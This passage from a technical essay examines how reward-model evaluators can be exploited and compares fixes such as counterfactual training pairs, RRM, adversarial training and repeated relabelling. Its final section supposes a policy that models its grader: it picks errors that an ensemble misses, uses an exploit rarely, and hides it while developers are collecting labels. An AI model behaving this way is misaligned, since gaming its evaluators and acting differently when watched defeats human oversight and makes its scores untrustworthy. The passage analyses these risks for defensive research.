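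Flattening targets narrow peaks. It has no effect on a steady slope, because a linear score drops by the same amount everywhere when the image moves by ρ, and subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged. With the leftover slope of 0.5, the optimizer would move off the line exactly as before. Flattening also wouldn't change the straight-line evaluator's preference for x = 10. It therefore addresses only those off-manifold errors that vary over short distances, though it could also smooth out equally narrow errors on the manifold.

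### Training on counterfactual pairs

None of these methods specifically targets causal Goodhart. In the padding example, the evaluator has to be trained on labelled answers in which padding and information vary separately. Causally augmented training supplies them by adding artificial pairs that differ in only one feature. For example, a developer might pad an answer without adding information and label the two versions as equally good.

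The pairs have a cost if the feature is a useful clue. Suppose the evaluator has access to the length of an answer and to a rough measure of its information, J, equal to the true informativeness plus noise with a variance of 1. Trained on natural answers, its best prediction of quality is

0.67 · length + 0.17 · J,

so two points of padding raise the score by 1.33. If counterfactual pairs force the weight on length to zero, the best prediction becomes 0.5 · J and padding no longer pays. But J alone is a noisier guide. The average quality of the best-of-1,000 answer falls from 2.96 to 2.29, so fixing the causal problem has made the regressional one worse. An evaluator that can recognise padding in the text avoids this trade-off by subtracting the padding from the length. Counterfactual pairs can teach it to do so if they include enough varied examples.

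A developer who uses best-of-n may therefore want an evaluator that takes length into account, while one who trains the generator may not, because best-of-n only selects among the generator's answers and training intervenes on how it produces them.

Counterfactual pairs also require the developer to know which feature is misleading. Pairs that vary length teach the evaluator nothing about jargon or confident phrasing. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty was followed by more confident and less accurate answers, which suggests that optimization may shift to another feature. Correction can also go too far, as Fein and colleagues found with newer evaluators that favoured concise answers even when those answers were wrong. If a language model writes the pairs, unrequested changes like those Reber and colleagues had to cancel out can teach the evaluator false associations,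 such as one between brevity and good spelling.

A less targeted approach, RRM, needs no list of suspect features. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes RRM as adding comparisons between a response to the prompt and random responses to other prompts. An off-topic response may be just as long and well formatted as the relevant one, so these comparisons should make the evaluator rely less on features unrelated to the prompt. RRM can't remove a bias that favours one relevant answer over another, such as a preference for agreeing with the user. In the paper's experiments, RRM competed strongly with Adv-RM, although training against Adv-RM's evaluators was more stable. The two methods can be combined.

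### A policy that models its grader

All of these methods become less reliable if the policy has a goal of its own and can predict how an evaluator will score an output. It could then choose errors that the ensemble doesn't flag, even without knowing the evaluators' parameters. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues found a preference for lists in every member of an ensemble, and a capable policy could infer that kind of bias from general knowledge about preference data. Keeping one evaluator secret and using it only for checks would protect against exploits that depend on its seed, but not against a bias it shares with the others.

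Adversarial training covers only the exploits that the attacking generator finds. In Adv-RM, the attacker looks for responses on which evaluators disagree, so it would miss exploits by a policy that avoids disagreement. When the attack stops succeeding, this attacker has run out of exploits, but a more capable one might still find some.

Repeated relabelling is harder to evade because people examine the policy's actual outputs, but sampling can miss rare exploits. Suppose a policy uses an exploit in one answer out of 10,000. A round of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 answers, so the chance that at least one shows the exploit is 18%, rising to 55% over four rounds. The rater must then recognise the fault. A policy that can detect when developers are collecting labels could avoid the exploit altogether during those periods. However, an exploit that adds 20 points to an answer's score raises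 the average by only 0.002 if it appears once in 10,000 answers. Using it so rarely would therefore mainly benefit a policy with a goal other than a high average score.

A more accurate evaluator leaves fewer errors to exploit, whatever the policy's strategy, so larger evaluators and better labels still help, though how much is unknown. The generators in these experiments were small by present standards (the language models had at most 8 billion parameters), and they were rewarded only for raising a score. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how well the same changes would work against a policy that plans around them.
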